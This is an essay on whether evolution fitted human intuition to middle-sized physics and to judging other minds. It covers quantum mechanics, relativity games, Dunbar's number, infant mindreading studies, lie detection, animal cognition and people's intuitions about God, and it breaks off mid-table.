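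In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago. They report that evolution has fitted humans to middle-sized objects, slow speeds and weak gravity, and they predict that humans will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes. Their description of human intuition is roughly the mesocosm thesis. Their prediction was wrong, since humans have come to understand curved space-time although their biology has hardly changed.

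The story is a good warning against such forecasts, but it can't show that people will eventually understand everything. We can count only the discoveries people have made, and anything they were unable to discover wouldn't appear on a list of failures. Boudry and colleagues want mysterians to prove that no possible combination of tools would solve a given problem. Hardly anyone could prove that about any problem, so the demand is a reason to reject McGinn's confident "never" but not a "perhaps never". Boudry and colleagues accept that some areas may never be fully represented.

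In The Conversation, Boudry adds an objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A dog can neither understand nor answer the question of whether there is a largest prime number, whereas people understand the questions that supposedly lie beyond them. This weakens the analogy with animals, but it doesn't show that everyone who can understand a question could understand its answer. A bright ten-year-old can follow the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but few adults can follow the proof, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to find.

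Vlerick prefers to talk about constraints instead of limits. He points out that there are infinitely many numbers between 1 and 2, but also plenty outside that range. Human scientists might likewise be able to form endless theories, but not some that alien scientists could. That wouldn't necessarily put part of the world beyond our understanding, because different theories can describe the same thing.

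Vlerick also warns that inherited intuitions can influence science. In 1950 the biologist Ernst Mayr placed all human ancestors and their close relatives in a single line leading to *Homo sapiens*, although evolution normally branches. Later finds such as *Homo floresiensis*, a small-brained species from Indonesia, don't fit a single line. Vlerick suspects that an inborn habit of separating humans sharply from other animals influenced researchers, though he accepts that cultural influences may also explain the mistake. If he is right, intuition can still affect scientists' thinking when they study things outside the mesocosm, especially in fields with little explicit theory to correct it.

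### The quantum case

Boudry and colleagues test their distinctions on quantum mechanics, perhaps the hardest theory to make sense of. The theory assigns each possible result of a measurement a number called an amplitude, and the probability of that result is the square of the amplitude's size. Amplitudes are complex numbers, which have a direction, or phase, as well as a size, so two of them can reinforce each other or cancel out when added.

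Suppose a source fires electrons at a barrier with two slits. With either slit open alone, 1 per cent of them land on a certain small patch of the screen behind the barrier. Intuitively, 2 per cent should land there with both open. In quantum mechanics, each path has an amplitude of size 0.1, and the probability is the square of the total amplitude. If the phases agree, the total is 0.2 and the probability is 4 per cent. If they are opposite, the total is zero, so opening the second slit stops electrons from landing on the patch. Ordinary probabilities can't cancel like this when added, because they are never negative.

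Physicists don't even need to agree on what an amplitude represents. They can do without amplitudes by using Wigner functions, which resemble ordinary probability distributions except that they can take negative values. Both methods give the same predictions, and neither comes with a picture that everyone accepts.

Physicists get some intuitive understanding of the theory through metaphor. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, and students still learn this model before finding out where it fails. But a solar system with a moving Earth was itself hard to believe at first. Isaac Newton made orbits easier to understand by comparing them to the path of something more familiar, a cannonball fired from a mountaintop so fast that it keeps falling around the Earth.

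Some apparently quantum mysteries turn out to be mostly about waves. A short pulse on a rope has a fairly definite position but no definite wavelength, while a long train of ripples has a definite wavelength but no single position. For waves of every kind,

Δx Δk ≥ 1/2

where Δx is the spread in position and Δk is the spread in wavenumber, which is 2π divided by the wavelength. Quantum mechanics adds that a particle's momentum is p = ħk, where ħ is a very small constant of nature. Multiplying both sides by ħ gives Heisenberg's uncertainty principle:

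Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2

Anyone who has played with a rope can follow most of this. The relation p = ħk remains strange, because nothing about a rope explains why a particle should have a wavelength.

Boudry and colleagues claim, without testing it, that experienced physicists can often tell roughly what a calculation will yield before doing it, or sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. The claim is plausible because textbook problems have definite answers that students can check quickly, which Kahneman and Klein say trained intuition requires. Even these experts still need the mathematics, and Boudry and colleagues doubt that they ever reach complete intuitive understanding.

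### Does training change intuition?

Boudry and colleagues are hopeful partly because people have got used to strange ideas before. They quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who says that the ideas that the Earth moves and that microbes can kill were once as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics is now. Since people came to accept those ideas, they may in time find space-time curvature natural too.

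In *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions* (2012), Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked college students to judge as quickly as possible whether statements from ten areas of science and mathematics were true. Science and naive belief agree on some of the statements, such as that the Moon goes around the Earth, and disagree on others, such as that the Earth goes around the Sun. Students were slower and less accurate where the two disagree. They had known about the Earth's motion since childhood, so familiarity may have removed the surprise without removing the older intuition.

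The students may have known the counterintuitive science less well, which would also slow them down, so professional scientists are a better test. In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations, some of which wrongly gave nature a purpose, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Scientists who had to answer quickly accepted more of these false explanations than scientists who could take their time, though they still answered control questions accurately.

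Overall, the scientists accepted fewer false explanations than undergraduates or other adults. Humanities scholars did about as well as the scientists, so years of education may help more than scientific training in particular. The experiment has little to do with scale, since a mistake about the purpose of trees doesn't involve anything very large or very small. But it is good evidence that an early intuition can survive decades of training.

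These results are compatible with what Boudry and colleagues say about physicists. A person can acquire a new intuition but keep the old one, and may fall back on it when there is no time to think. If so, an expert's considered answer deserves more trust than her first reaction, even in her own field.

### Raising children on quantum games

Dawkins asked in his talk whether practice could free people from Middle World, and said he didn't know. He proposed that children play computer games from early childhood in which balls pass through two slits and behave as quantum particles do. In another game, moving objects would shorten along their direction of motion, an effect called the Lorentz contraction. Their length is multiplied by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is their speed and c is the speed of light. If a game lowered the speed of light to 10 metres a second, a five-metre car passing at 6 metres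 a second would measure four metres.

Light from different parts of the car takes different times to reach the eye, so the car wouldn't simply look squashed. Roger Penrose showed in 1959 that a sphere moving past at any speed keeps a circular outline. A game designer therefore has to decide whether to show what a player would measure or what a player would see, and a game that confused the two could teach children strong but wrong intuitions about physics.

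In 2010, Dominic McGrath and colleagues evaluated something similar, a game-like simulator called Real Time Relativity, in which students at two universities flew past objects at close to the speed of light. The students found the subject less abstract afterwards and got better at conceptual questions, and their exam results improved slightly. This is encouraging, but they were already studying relativity, and an exam leaves time to reason. Giving the players little time to answer, as Kelemen and colleagues did with scientists, would test intuition better.

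Children could learn from the quantum game where the balls tend to land, and might come to expect certain patches to empty when the second slit opens. That would be a real intuition about results. But if intuitive understanding means picturing what happens between the slits and the screen, the designers would have to choose a picture, and physicists don't agree on one.

### What took intuition's place

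Where people have successfully left intuition behind, they have usually had measurements that didn't depend on what seemed plausible and a theory that predicted them. In many cases the theory also explained why the old intuition had worked so well:

| Old intuition | Measurement | Theory that predicts it | Where the intuition still nearly works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier things fall faster | Timed falls in air, in water and in a vacuum | Newton's laws, with resistance from the air or water | Similar bodies that have reached a steady speed in a fluid |
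| The Earth stands still | Positions of planets, and small yearly shifts in the positions of stars | Newton's laws of motion and gravity | Short distances and times on the ground |
| Speeds simply add up | The speed of light, which is the same for every observer in steady motion | Special relativity | Speeds far below that of light |
| Objects always have a definite position | Patterns of electrons behind two slits | Quantum mechanics | Large objects, for which interference is too fine to detect |

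Physicists can calculate how nearly right the intuition about speeds is. If two trains approach each other at speeds u and v, common sense puts their closing speed, as a passenger on one of them would measure it, at u + v. Special relativity gives

(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

When two vehicles approach each other at 30 metres per second each, their closing speed is less than a trillionth of a metre per second below the expected 60. A passenger could not notice the difference, and getting it right could not have helped our ancestors. If two spacecraft approach each other at half the speed of light each, common sense predicts a closing speed equal to the speed of light, but the correct answer is 80 per cent of that.

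Some old intuitions don't return in this way. The belief that something too small to see can't kill a person isn't approximately true under any special conditions, although the size of germs explains why people held it. In quantum mechanics, the recovery is incomplete. Physicists can explain why large objects don't show visible interference, but they still disagree about why a measurement has one definite result.

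Measurement is the hardest of these to do without. The reasoning about the tesseract is correct whether or not space has a fourth dimension, and people could find out whether it does only by measuring.

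## Did selection also fit human cognition to judging other minds?

At the end of his 2005 talk, Dawkins said that moles live underground, monkeys live among branches, and humans live among other humans, in "a social version of Middle World". Our ancestors needed to guess what the people around them would do next, so natural selection made us good intuitive psychologists.

Dawkins also thinks that a person is, strictly speaking, an elaborate machine. A scientist who applied this consistently would react to a child-murderer by saying that the unit has a faulty component and needs repairing. Hardly anyone does, and Dawkins admits that he doesn't either. He thinks this is because predicting a neighbour's behaviour from the machinery in his head would take far too long. Treating the neighbour as someone with desires, intentions and guilt gives a quick answer that is usually good enough. The habit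 works so well that people extend it to things without minds. Dawkins's example is Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a British television comedy, who thrashes his car to teach it a lesson when it won't start. Dawkins thinks religious believers make the same mistake about the universe.

Fawlty's car is an ordinary middle-sized object, so his mistake has nothing to do with scale. If people's ability to judge minds has a range, it must be a range of minds and groups, which we can call the social mesocosm. Judging minds, which psychologists call theory of mind or mindreading, means working out what another agent perceives, believes, wants and will do. Dawkins gave no evidence in the talk that selection had fitted people for this, but other researchers had been looking for such evidence since the 1970s.

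### Clever apes with easy lives

The best-known argument that social life shaped the human mind comes from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's *The social function of intellect* (1976). Humphrey was puzzled that apes reason impressively in laboratories when their lives in the wild hardly seem to require it. During two months of watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, he saw animals with plenty of food, few predators and little to do except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees do use tools, such as probes for termite hills, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying one another. Selection doesn't usually maintain an ability that uses a lot of resources if the animal never needs it, so Humphrey argued that apes need their intelligence to deal with one another.

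An ape depends on its group for protection and to learn from its elders, but it competes with the same animals for food and mates. It has to predict what they will do, and they will react to what it does. In Humphrey's view, Robinson Crusoe's life became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived. He compares dealing with others to chess. If each player has three reasonable moves each turn, someone who looks two moves ahead on each side has to consider 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 sequences.

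If animals that outwit their companions leave more offspring, the next generation is cleverer, and each animal in it faces cleverer companions. Humphrey called this a ratchet and guessed that it would stop when social disputes took up too much time. The physical mesocosm has no such ratchet, since stones don't become harder to predict as people get better at predicting them.

Humphrey also expected a mind built for social life to treat things as social partners. His examples are people who bargain with nature through prayer or sacrifice, and a gambler who keeps betting on red after losing on it, as if the roulette wheel would eventually give in. The gambler example is weak, because he may just believe that red and black have to even out. Humphrey thought the habit had sometimes been useful, because a gardener who adjusts her care to how her plants respond is in something like a social exchange.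 According to the blog post *Nicholas Humphrey* (2010), Dawkins cited this work in a 1984 article, long before he brought up Basil Fawlty.

In a postscript, Humphrey admitted that too much of the evidence was anecdotal. His theory predicts that species with more complex societies will be more intelligent. Wolves looked like an exception because they have complex societies but didn't seem clever enough, and so did orang-utans, which are clever but didn't seem social enough. But nobody had agreed how to measure social complexity or intelligence. He wanted a laboratory test in which an animal could reach its goal only by adapting to a partner that kept changing in response, and suggested that the partner could be a computer-controlled "social robot".

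### Neocortex and group size

The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar found something measurable. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, compared 36 genera of primates by the size of their groups and of their neocortex, the outer part of the brain that scientists associate most with reasoning. The best-fitting line was

log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log C

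where N is the average group size, C is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain, and the logarithms are to base 10. This ratio accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in group size. Dunbar's explanation is that a primate has to keep track of relationships, whose number grows much faster than the group. There are 1,225 possible pairs in a group of 50 and 11,175 in a group of 150. Dunbar (1998), in *The Social Brain Hypothesis*, added that neocortex size did not correlate with ecological measures such as the share of fruit in the diet or the size of the area an animal ranges over.

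The human neocortex ratio is about 4.1, which gives a group size of 148. This is the origin of "Dunbar's number", the popular claim that a person can maintain about 150 stable relationships. But the human ratio is about 50 per cent larger than that of any other primate, so Dunbar had to extend his line well past the data. He acknowledged that statisticians frown on this. The line is also so steep that a human ratio 10 per cent higher would give a predicted group 38 per cent larger.

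Dunbar then looked for human groups of the predicted size. In hunter-gatherer and small farming societies, he found camps of 30 to 50 people, clans or villages of 100 to 200, and tribes of 500 to 2,500. The nine clans or villages with accurate counts averaged 148. He was looking for any level of grouping that matched and had three to choose from, which weakens the evidence. But he had a reason to favour the middle level, since its members know each other personally.

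Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with more species and with two statistical methods that allow for related species resembling each other:

| Analysis | Predicted human group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, neocortex ratio | 148 | 100 to 231 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, neocortex ratio, Bayesian | 109 | 5 to 520 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, neocortex ratio, least squares | 42 | 5 to 336 |
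| Lindenfors and colleagues, neocortex and rest of brain separately, Bayesian | 69 | 4 to 292 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, neocortex and rest of brain separately, least squares | 16 | 2 to 128 |

The Swedish Tax Authority had reorganised its offices to stay within 150 people, but an interval from 5 to 520 is too wide to guide office planning. Lindenfors and colleagues conclude that people have no hard cognitive limit on their social lives. The intervals support only the weaker conclusion that nobody can work out the limit from the brains of other primates, which leaves open whether people have one.

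Researchers can also count people's relationships directly. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (2020) lists studies of Christmas card lists, wedding guests, phone calls and Facebook friends, in which the average network has about 154 people. But the averages of the individual studies range from 78 to 250, and the studies count different kinds of relationships, such as wedding guests and Facebook friends. People probably know a limited number of others well, but the evidence doesn't justify setting the limit of the social mesocosm at 150.

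### Fruit or company

A more basic objection is that food may explain the size of primate brains better than social life does. Alex DeCasien, then a doctoral student, noticed that one earlier study had found the largest brains in monogamous primates, while another had found them in species where several males and several females live and mate together. DeCasien recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that both teams took their result as support for the social brain hypothesis, but a hypothesis that fits two such different results is hard to test.

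DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham then compared 144 species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). They report that fruit-eating primates have larger brains than leaf-eating ones, after allowing for body size and ancestry, and that neither group size nor mating system predicts brain size. Fruit ripens in scattered places at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought than eating leaves. Fruit also provides more energy for a large brain.

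Other researchers have since disagreed about how to read the data. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) used a model in which species take time to adapt to a new way of life. It found that brains tended to grow when species moved to more complex social systems and to shrink when species started eating leaves. But group size, the measure Dunbar had relied on, had a slightly negative effect. Doubling it would reduce brain size by 2.7 per cent over the 73 million years of the family tree.

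The two sides are partly measuring different things. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 analyses and found that social measures correlated with neocortex size, while diet correlated with the size of the whole brain relative to the body. Both results could therefore be right, but the data may not be good enough to support either. *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) found that a reported link between eating fruit and brain size was no longer statistically significant in a larger dataset, and that other results also appeared or disappeared depending on the dataset.

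This dispute is weaker evidence about how people judge minds than either side's headlines suggest. Selection could have fitted people to judge minds even if primate brains grew because of eating fruit, since a small change in how a brain works need not make it bigger. DeCasien raises the possibility that humans first evolved larger brains for technology and then used them for social life. Even a perfect correlation between brain size and group size would not show what the extra brain tissue did. It might have helped animals remember faces, for example, without giving them any grasp of what others believe. Studying people's judgements directly would provide better evidence.

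### Triangles with intentions

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published *A Study of Apparent Behavior*, in which they showed 34 students a two-and-a-half-minute film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened, and only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others described living things, usually people, who fought and chased each other. Researchers have since obtained such stories from much shorter films. *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023) mentions animations of 13 to 23 seconds that convey a range of plots besides conflict.

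The students knew that triangles have no feelings, as Fawlty presumably knows that his car has none. Their reaction shows how readily people see minds behind behaviour. It is less clear that they were mistaken, because somebody planned those movements, and a viewer who sees a bully chasing a victim may have understood what the film-makers wanted to convey.

The film also does not show whether the tendency is inherited, because Heider and Simmel's students had spent about twenty years among people. If the tendency were old and widespread among primates, monkeys might share it. Schafroth, Basile and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes*, showed similar films to rhesus monkeys and recorded where they looked. People look longest at the shapes in films that suggest thoughts and intentions, but the researchers found no evidence that the monkeys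 attributed either to the shapes. Humans may have evolved the tendency after their ancestors separated from those of macaques, each person may learn it, or monkeys may not be interested in animated shapes.

### What babies expect of people

Since babies have had less time to learn, psychologists have tested whether they can already judge minds. The standard test for older children is whether they understand that someone can hold a false belief. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another doll moves it to a box. When asked where Sally will look for the marble, most three-year-olds point to the box, where it is. By about five, most children point to the basket, where Sally believes it is.

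Three-year-olds may fail false-belief tests because the question is confusing. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon avoided questions by measuring how long 15-month-old infants looked at a scene. In the scene, a toy moved to a new place without a woman seeing it move. The infants looked longer when she reached for the new place than when she reached for the old one, which suggests that they expected her to act on a false belief. But they might instead have learned that people look for things where they last saw them, a rule about behaviour that doesn't involve beliefs. Some later experiments of this type have not reproduced the early findings.

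Another famous experiment, by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom in 2007, tested whether infants prefer helpful characters. The infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If they had chosen at random, 14 or more would have picked the helper in only about one in 480 experiments.

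But other laboratories have struggled to get the same result. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reports an experiment, conducted with detailed advice from Hamlin, in which 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. In a related experiment by Hamlin and Wynn, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another to open a box. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to replicate that result, each with a different group of experimenters.

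In the largest replication attempt, researchers from 37 laboratories, led by Kelsey Lucca, analysed the choices of 567 infants. About 49 per cent of those who saw the social version of the hill scene chose the helper. With so many infants, the lack of a preference is unlikely to be due to chance. The infants in the original study may have responded to something other than helping. Damian Scarf and colleagues had suggested in 2012 that they liked the helper because the climber bounced happily at the top of the hill.

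Still, infants may notice helping without reaching for the helper. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) used a scene with a ball instead of a hill, measured looking, and found that infants looked more at the helper. The paper suggests that looking may be the more sensitive measure, since an infant reaches only once and may do so for many reasons. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026) reports that, over a decade of such joint projects, some infant findings have replicated well and others haven't, and that larger samples alone can't fix the methods. For now, infant studies provide weak support for the claim that people inherit an understanding of beliefs or of kindness.

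### Learning to read minds

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people inherit much less than this. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she compares reading minds to reading print. Children take years to learn either skill, with help from people who already have it, and adults use both so easily that they forget having learned them. Brain scans show areas that specialise in judging minds, but literate people also have an area that specialises in written words, and nobody thinks natural selection put it there. On her view, mind reading improved over generations because groups passed on better ways of talking about minds, with little genetic change.

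Some of the best evidence for her view comes from deaf people in Nicaragua. Before special schools opened in the late 1970s, they had no shared language, and the first pupils created a sign language with few signs for thinking and believing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that adults from this first group did worse on a picture-based false-belief test than younger signers, who had more such signs. Two years later, the older signers had learned more of them and did better on the test. They had lived among people all their lives, so watching others was apparently not enough to develop the ability. The study was small, though, and people could inherit much of an ability that they need language to develop.

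Heyes and the neuroscientist Chris Frith proposed a compromise in 2014, in which infants have mechanisms that produce accurate expectations about behaviour, and children later learn from other people how to reason explicitly about beliefs and desires. If they are right, selection fitted people to follow gaze and anticipate movements, and culture supplied most of what Dawkins calls intuitive psychology.

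Whether natural selection or instruction formed people's intuitions about other minds matters for how far the social mesocosm could stretch. Genes change slowly, but a culture could teach its children within a few years to think about unfamiliar minds, as schools now teach algebra. The difference matters less for explaining people's present intuitions, because either process would have formed them around minds that were nearly all human.

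### Seeing agents who aren't there

People also treat things as minds, and there is an evolutionary explanation for this that doesn't depend on accuracy. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that it is better for a hiker to mistake a boulder for a bear than the reverse. He thought that religion grew out of such mistakes, and the psychologist Justin Barrett later proposed that humans have a "hyperactive" device for detecting agents. In 2000 Martie Haselton and David Buss called this bias towards the less harmful mistake "error management".

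Suppose that an ancestor hears 10,000 rustles in the grass, and that an agent, such as a predator or an enemy, causes 1 per cent of them. Fleeing from nothing costs one unit of effort, and ignoring an agent costs 100. The ancestor's detector raises the alarm for 90 per cent of the agents, but also for 50 per cent of the harmless rustles:

| Response | Agents missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
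| Always flee | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Never flee | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Flee when the detector raises the alarm | 10 | 4,950 | 5,950 |

The detector does much better than either fixed response, as the general inequality for detectors implies. But only 90 of its 5,040 alarms are true, which is less than 2 per cent. A descendant who inherited it would often sense somebody in an empty wood, and the feeling would be poor evidence that anybody was there.

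A stricter detector could do better. If the ancestor could wait for slightly clearer signs, and so catch 74 per cent of the agents with false alarms for 26 per cent of the harmless rustles, the total harm would fall to 5,174. The jumpier detector does better only if missing an agent is more than about 149 times as bad as a false alarm. Even with the stricter detector, fewer than 3 per cent of the alarms would be true, because agents are so rare.

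It is also unclear why the ancestor should believe the alarms. After an alarm, the chance that an agent is present is about 1.8 per cent, so ignoring it would lead to an average loss of 1.8 units, and fleeing to a loss of slightly less than one. Someone who correctly thought the alarm was probably false would therefore still do best to run. Error management can more easily explain why people jump at noises than why they come to believe in spirits.

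Steven Pinker suggests a different explanation for that belief in *Is Science Killing The Soul*, a public discussion with Dawkins. Nobody can see another person's mind, so people already have to assume something invisible to explain behaviour. He thinks it is easy to go from that to believing in minds that exist without a body. If so, ordinary mindreading would lead people to believe in spirits even if they had no special bias towards seeing agents.

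### What selection would reward

None of this evidence shows in detail what people inherit for judging minds, but it is hard to believe that selection had no effect on how they do it. People who couldn't tell a friend from a rival, or a threat from a joke, have always been at a disadvantage. Selection would favour the kind of accuracy that helps someone deal with friends and rivals in time to make a difference.

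This kind of accuracy doesn't need a correct theory of how minds work. A person can predict that an angry neighbour is about to hit someone without knowing what is happening in his neurons. Selection could not favour an ability to tell apart two neighbours who always behaved alike, even if their brains worked in completely different ways. People may therefore be very good at predicting one another and still be wrong about what a mind is.

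Our judgement of other minds may also be less accurate than our judgement of physical things, because people, unlike objects, gain by misleading each other. A rival may pretend to be a friend, for example. In Humphrey's ratchet, every improvement in detecting such deception makes better deception worthwhile. An observer could therefore inherit an excellent ability to judge minds and still often be wrong about a skilled liar.

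The rivals in that contest, as Humphrey points out, belonged to the same breeding community, so they had much the same senses, needs and fears as the people judging them. Under those conditions, asking what one would do in the other person's place is a good shortcut. Hunters also had to anticipate their prey, and everyone had to avoid predators, so human intuition probably covers some animals too. But selection never tested the shortcut on a nonhuman that could hold a conversation.

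## How well do people judge minds unlike their own?

Psychologists have begun to measure how well people judge the chatbots they now talk to every day. The results are hard to interpret on their own, because people often misjudge each other too. This section therefore starts with how well people judge human strangers and friends, then turns to animals, imagined superior beings and finally chatbots.

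People can see a mind where there is none, as Basil Fawlty did when he scolded his car. They can also be right that something has a mind, or at least behaves as if it had one, but misjudge its abilities or its aims. Someone can make any of these mistakes without making the others. A dog owner may be right that her dog has a mind and know how clever it is, but be wrong about why it is cowering.

### Strangers and friends

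The psychologist William Ickes developed a way to score how well one person reads another's thoughts. A hidden camera films two people in a waiting room. Afterwards, each watches the film alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Each then watches the film again, and the experimenter stops it at the moments the partner chose so that the viewer can guess what the partner was thinking or feeling. Independent raters give a guess 2 points if it essentially matches the partner's note, 1 if it is similar, and 0 if it is different. The viewer's empathic accuracy is their total as a percentage of the maximum.

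Strangers typically score about 20 per cent at guessing a partner's thoughts, and close friends about 30. If the partner had ten thoughts, a stranger's score would amount to one good guess, two near misses and seven failures. Ickes and his co-workers compared male friends with male strangers and found that the friends talked more and were more alike in sociability, but neither difference explained their advantage. The friends did better mainly because they could follow each other's thoughts about events in some other place or time. For example, a stranger can see that a man's attention has wandered but is unlikely to guess, as a friend might, that he is thinking about his sister's wedding.

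These scores are low, but the task is hard. Most passing thoughts don't affect what a person does next, so our ancestors would rarely have gained much by guessing them. When other experimenters removed the picture or the sound from such films, they found that viewers had relied mostly on the words. So a partner who supplied only words could still seem fairly easy to read.

### Liars

People judge others poorly when those others may be trying to mislead them. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or special aids. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

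The evidence suggests that this average does not hide a few gifted judges. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later looked at individual scores and found that the best, at about 75 per cent, were no higher than guessing would have produced among so many people. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones, which isn't very surprising, since interrogators seldom find out which of the people they believed were lying.

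Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, ask whether people fail to detect lies because they have a false stereotype of how liars behave. The main alternative explanation is that liars give very little away. A large review of 158 possible signs of lying supports this explanation, because most of the signs had no connection with lying and the rest were generally weak. This is roughly what we would expect from Humphrey's ratchet.

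The experiments may also make people look like worse judges than they are in ordinary life, because researchers usually make half of the statements lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this in mind, using truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. If only one statement in ten were a lie and people still recognised 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies, they would be right about 60 per cent of the time. Someone who believed everything would be right 90 per cent of the time. Only 12 per cent of the statements people called lies would be lies, hardly more than the 10 per cent expected if they made accusations at random.

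Trusting people by default is therefore sensible in a mostly honest community. Whether this works depends on how often speakers lie, which a listener can't tell from any one speaker's manner.

### What she thinks he wants

People also have to work out what others think about each other. "Anna thinks that Ben wants to leave" has two levels of mental states, and "Carl knows that Anna thinks that Ben wants to leave" has three. In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues reported that people could follow up to seven levels, whether they watched actors act out a situation or heard someone describe it. Jones, Trott and Bergen got the same result with both the original method and a stricter measure.

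But *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?* describes a more rigorous version of the task, on which people did far worse. At five levels of recursion, participants answered 80 per cent of the original questions correctly, but only 17 per cent of the revised ones. Moderate bonuses for good answers made no difference. In a second study, accuracy rose from 15 to 45 per cent when the researchers offered large bonuses, encouraged people to take their time and helped them with a strategy.

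The dispute is partly about what counts as following a level, since a viewer may follow a soap opera without working through every belief in it. Either way, someone who needs extra time and a strategy is no longer relying on intuition.

People usually reason fewer steps ahead when there is no story to help them. In 1995 the economist Rosemarie Nagel had groups of players each choose a number from 0 to 100. The prize went to whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to choose at random, and so to average 50, should choose about 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that far should choose about 22, and each further step brings the choice closer to zero. In the first round the average choice was about 37, and most players seem to have reasoned one or two steps ahead. That may well be enough for dealing with other people who reason no further.

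### Animals

Attributing human feelings to animals can work well. In 1946 the psychologist Donald Hebb reported that researchers at the Yerkes laboratories in Florida had spent two years trying to record their chimpanzees' temperaments without using words for emotion. They produced a very long list of separate acts in which nobody could find a pattern. When the staff went back to describing the animals' emotions and attitudes in everyday terms, a newcomer could quickly learn how to handle each animal safely.

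Chimpanzees are close relatives of ours, which probably helps us judge them. Dogs are more distant, but people have lived with them for thousands of years, and many owners are sure they can tell when a dog feels guilty. Alexandra Horowitz tested this in 2009 with 14 dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and then left the room. Horowitz varied whether the dog got to eat it, and sometimes misled the owner about what had happened. The dogs looked no guiltier when they had eaten the treat than when they hadn't. They looked guilty when their owners scolded them, and the look was more pronounced when the scolded dog had done nothing wrong.

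An owner who sees that look can still predict that the dog will keep its head down and stay out of the way. But she is wrong about what caused the look, and this matters when she uses it as evidence of what happened to the sofa.

It is harder to judge what an animal understands. In 1996 Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let young chimpanzees beg for food from either of two people, one of whom couldn't see them because, for example, she had a bucket over her head. The chimpanzees begged from her about as often as from the other person, which most people wouldn't expect of such a clever animal. They seemed not to understand seeing at all. Then in 2000 Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello made a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. The low-ranking animal preferred food that its rival couldn't see.

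Wild chimpanzees often compete for food and seldom get it by asking, so the begging test may have suited a human child better than a chimpanzee. Researchers who had worked with these animals for years could reach opposite conclusions about the same ability, depending on which situation they tested. Neither experiment fully settles whether chimpanzees understand seeing or have only learned useful rules about where a rival is facing.

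### God and the supercomputer

Researchers cannot study an all-knowing being directly, but they can check whether people's intuitions about one match their stated beliefs. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, did this with university students of many religions and none. In a questionnaire, 17 out of 18 agreed that God knows everything and can do several mental activities at once.

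The students also listened to eight short stories. In one, a boy is trapped between rocks in a river and prays for help. Although God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, he soon pushes a rock aside and frees the boy. After each story, the students heard a list of statements and had about two seconds to mark whether each one had been in the story. Some were about ordinary details, such as whether the boy was swimming alone. Others gave God a human limitation that the story hadn't mentioned, for example that he had just finished answering another prayer when he helped the boy.

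The students got 86 per cent of the ordinary details right but only 39 per cent of the statements about God. Most of the time, they misremembered God as moving around, needing to be near things to sense them, or attending to one thing at a time.

The correct answer to every statement about God was "no", so students who tended to say "yes" when unsure would also have done badly. Barrett and Keil avoided this problem in another study, in which 13 new participants rewrote four stories in their own words. Of the 52 versions, 26 added a human limitation. In one, God couldn't hear two birds singing because a jet was too loud. Only two versions added something to make clear that God had no such limits.

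Religious upbringing might have taught people this picture of God, so Barrett and Keil also invented a character called Uncomp, a supercomputer in the year 4093 with sensors on every square centimetre of the Earth. It had no central processor, could read minds, and could do many things in many places at once. Its parts never moved. Fifteen students heard the description twice, and all but one got full marks on a quiz about it. They still got only 49 per cent of the statements about Uncomp right, and some remembered it moving.

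In a further study, participants had the stories in front of them and no time limit. The table shows accuracy on statements about the main character as a percentage of accuracy on ordinary details:

| Main character | Task | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
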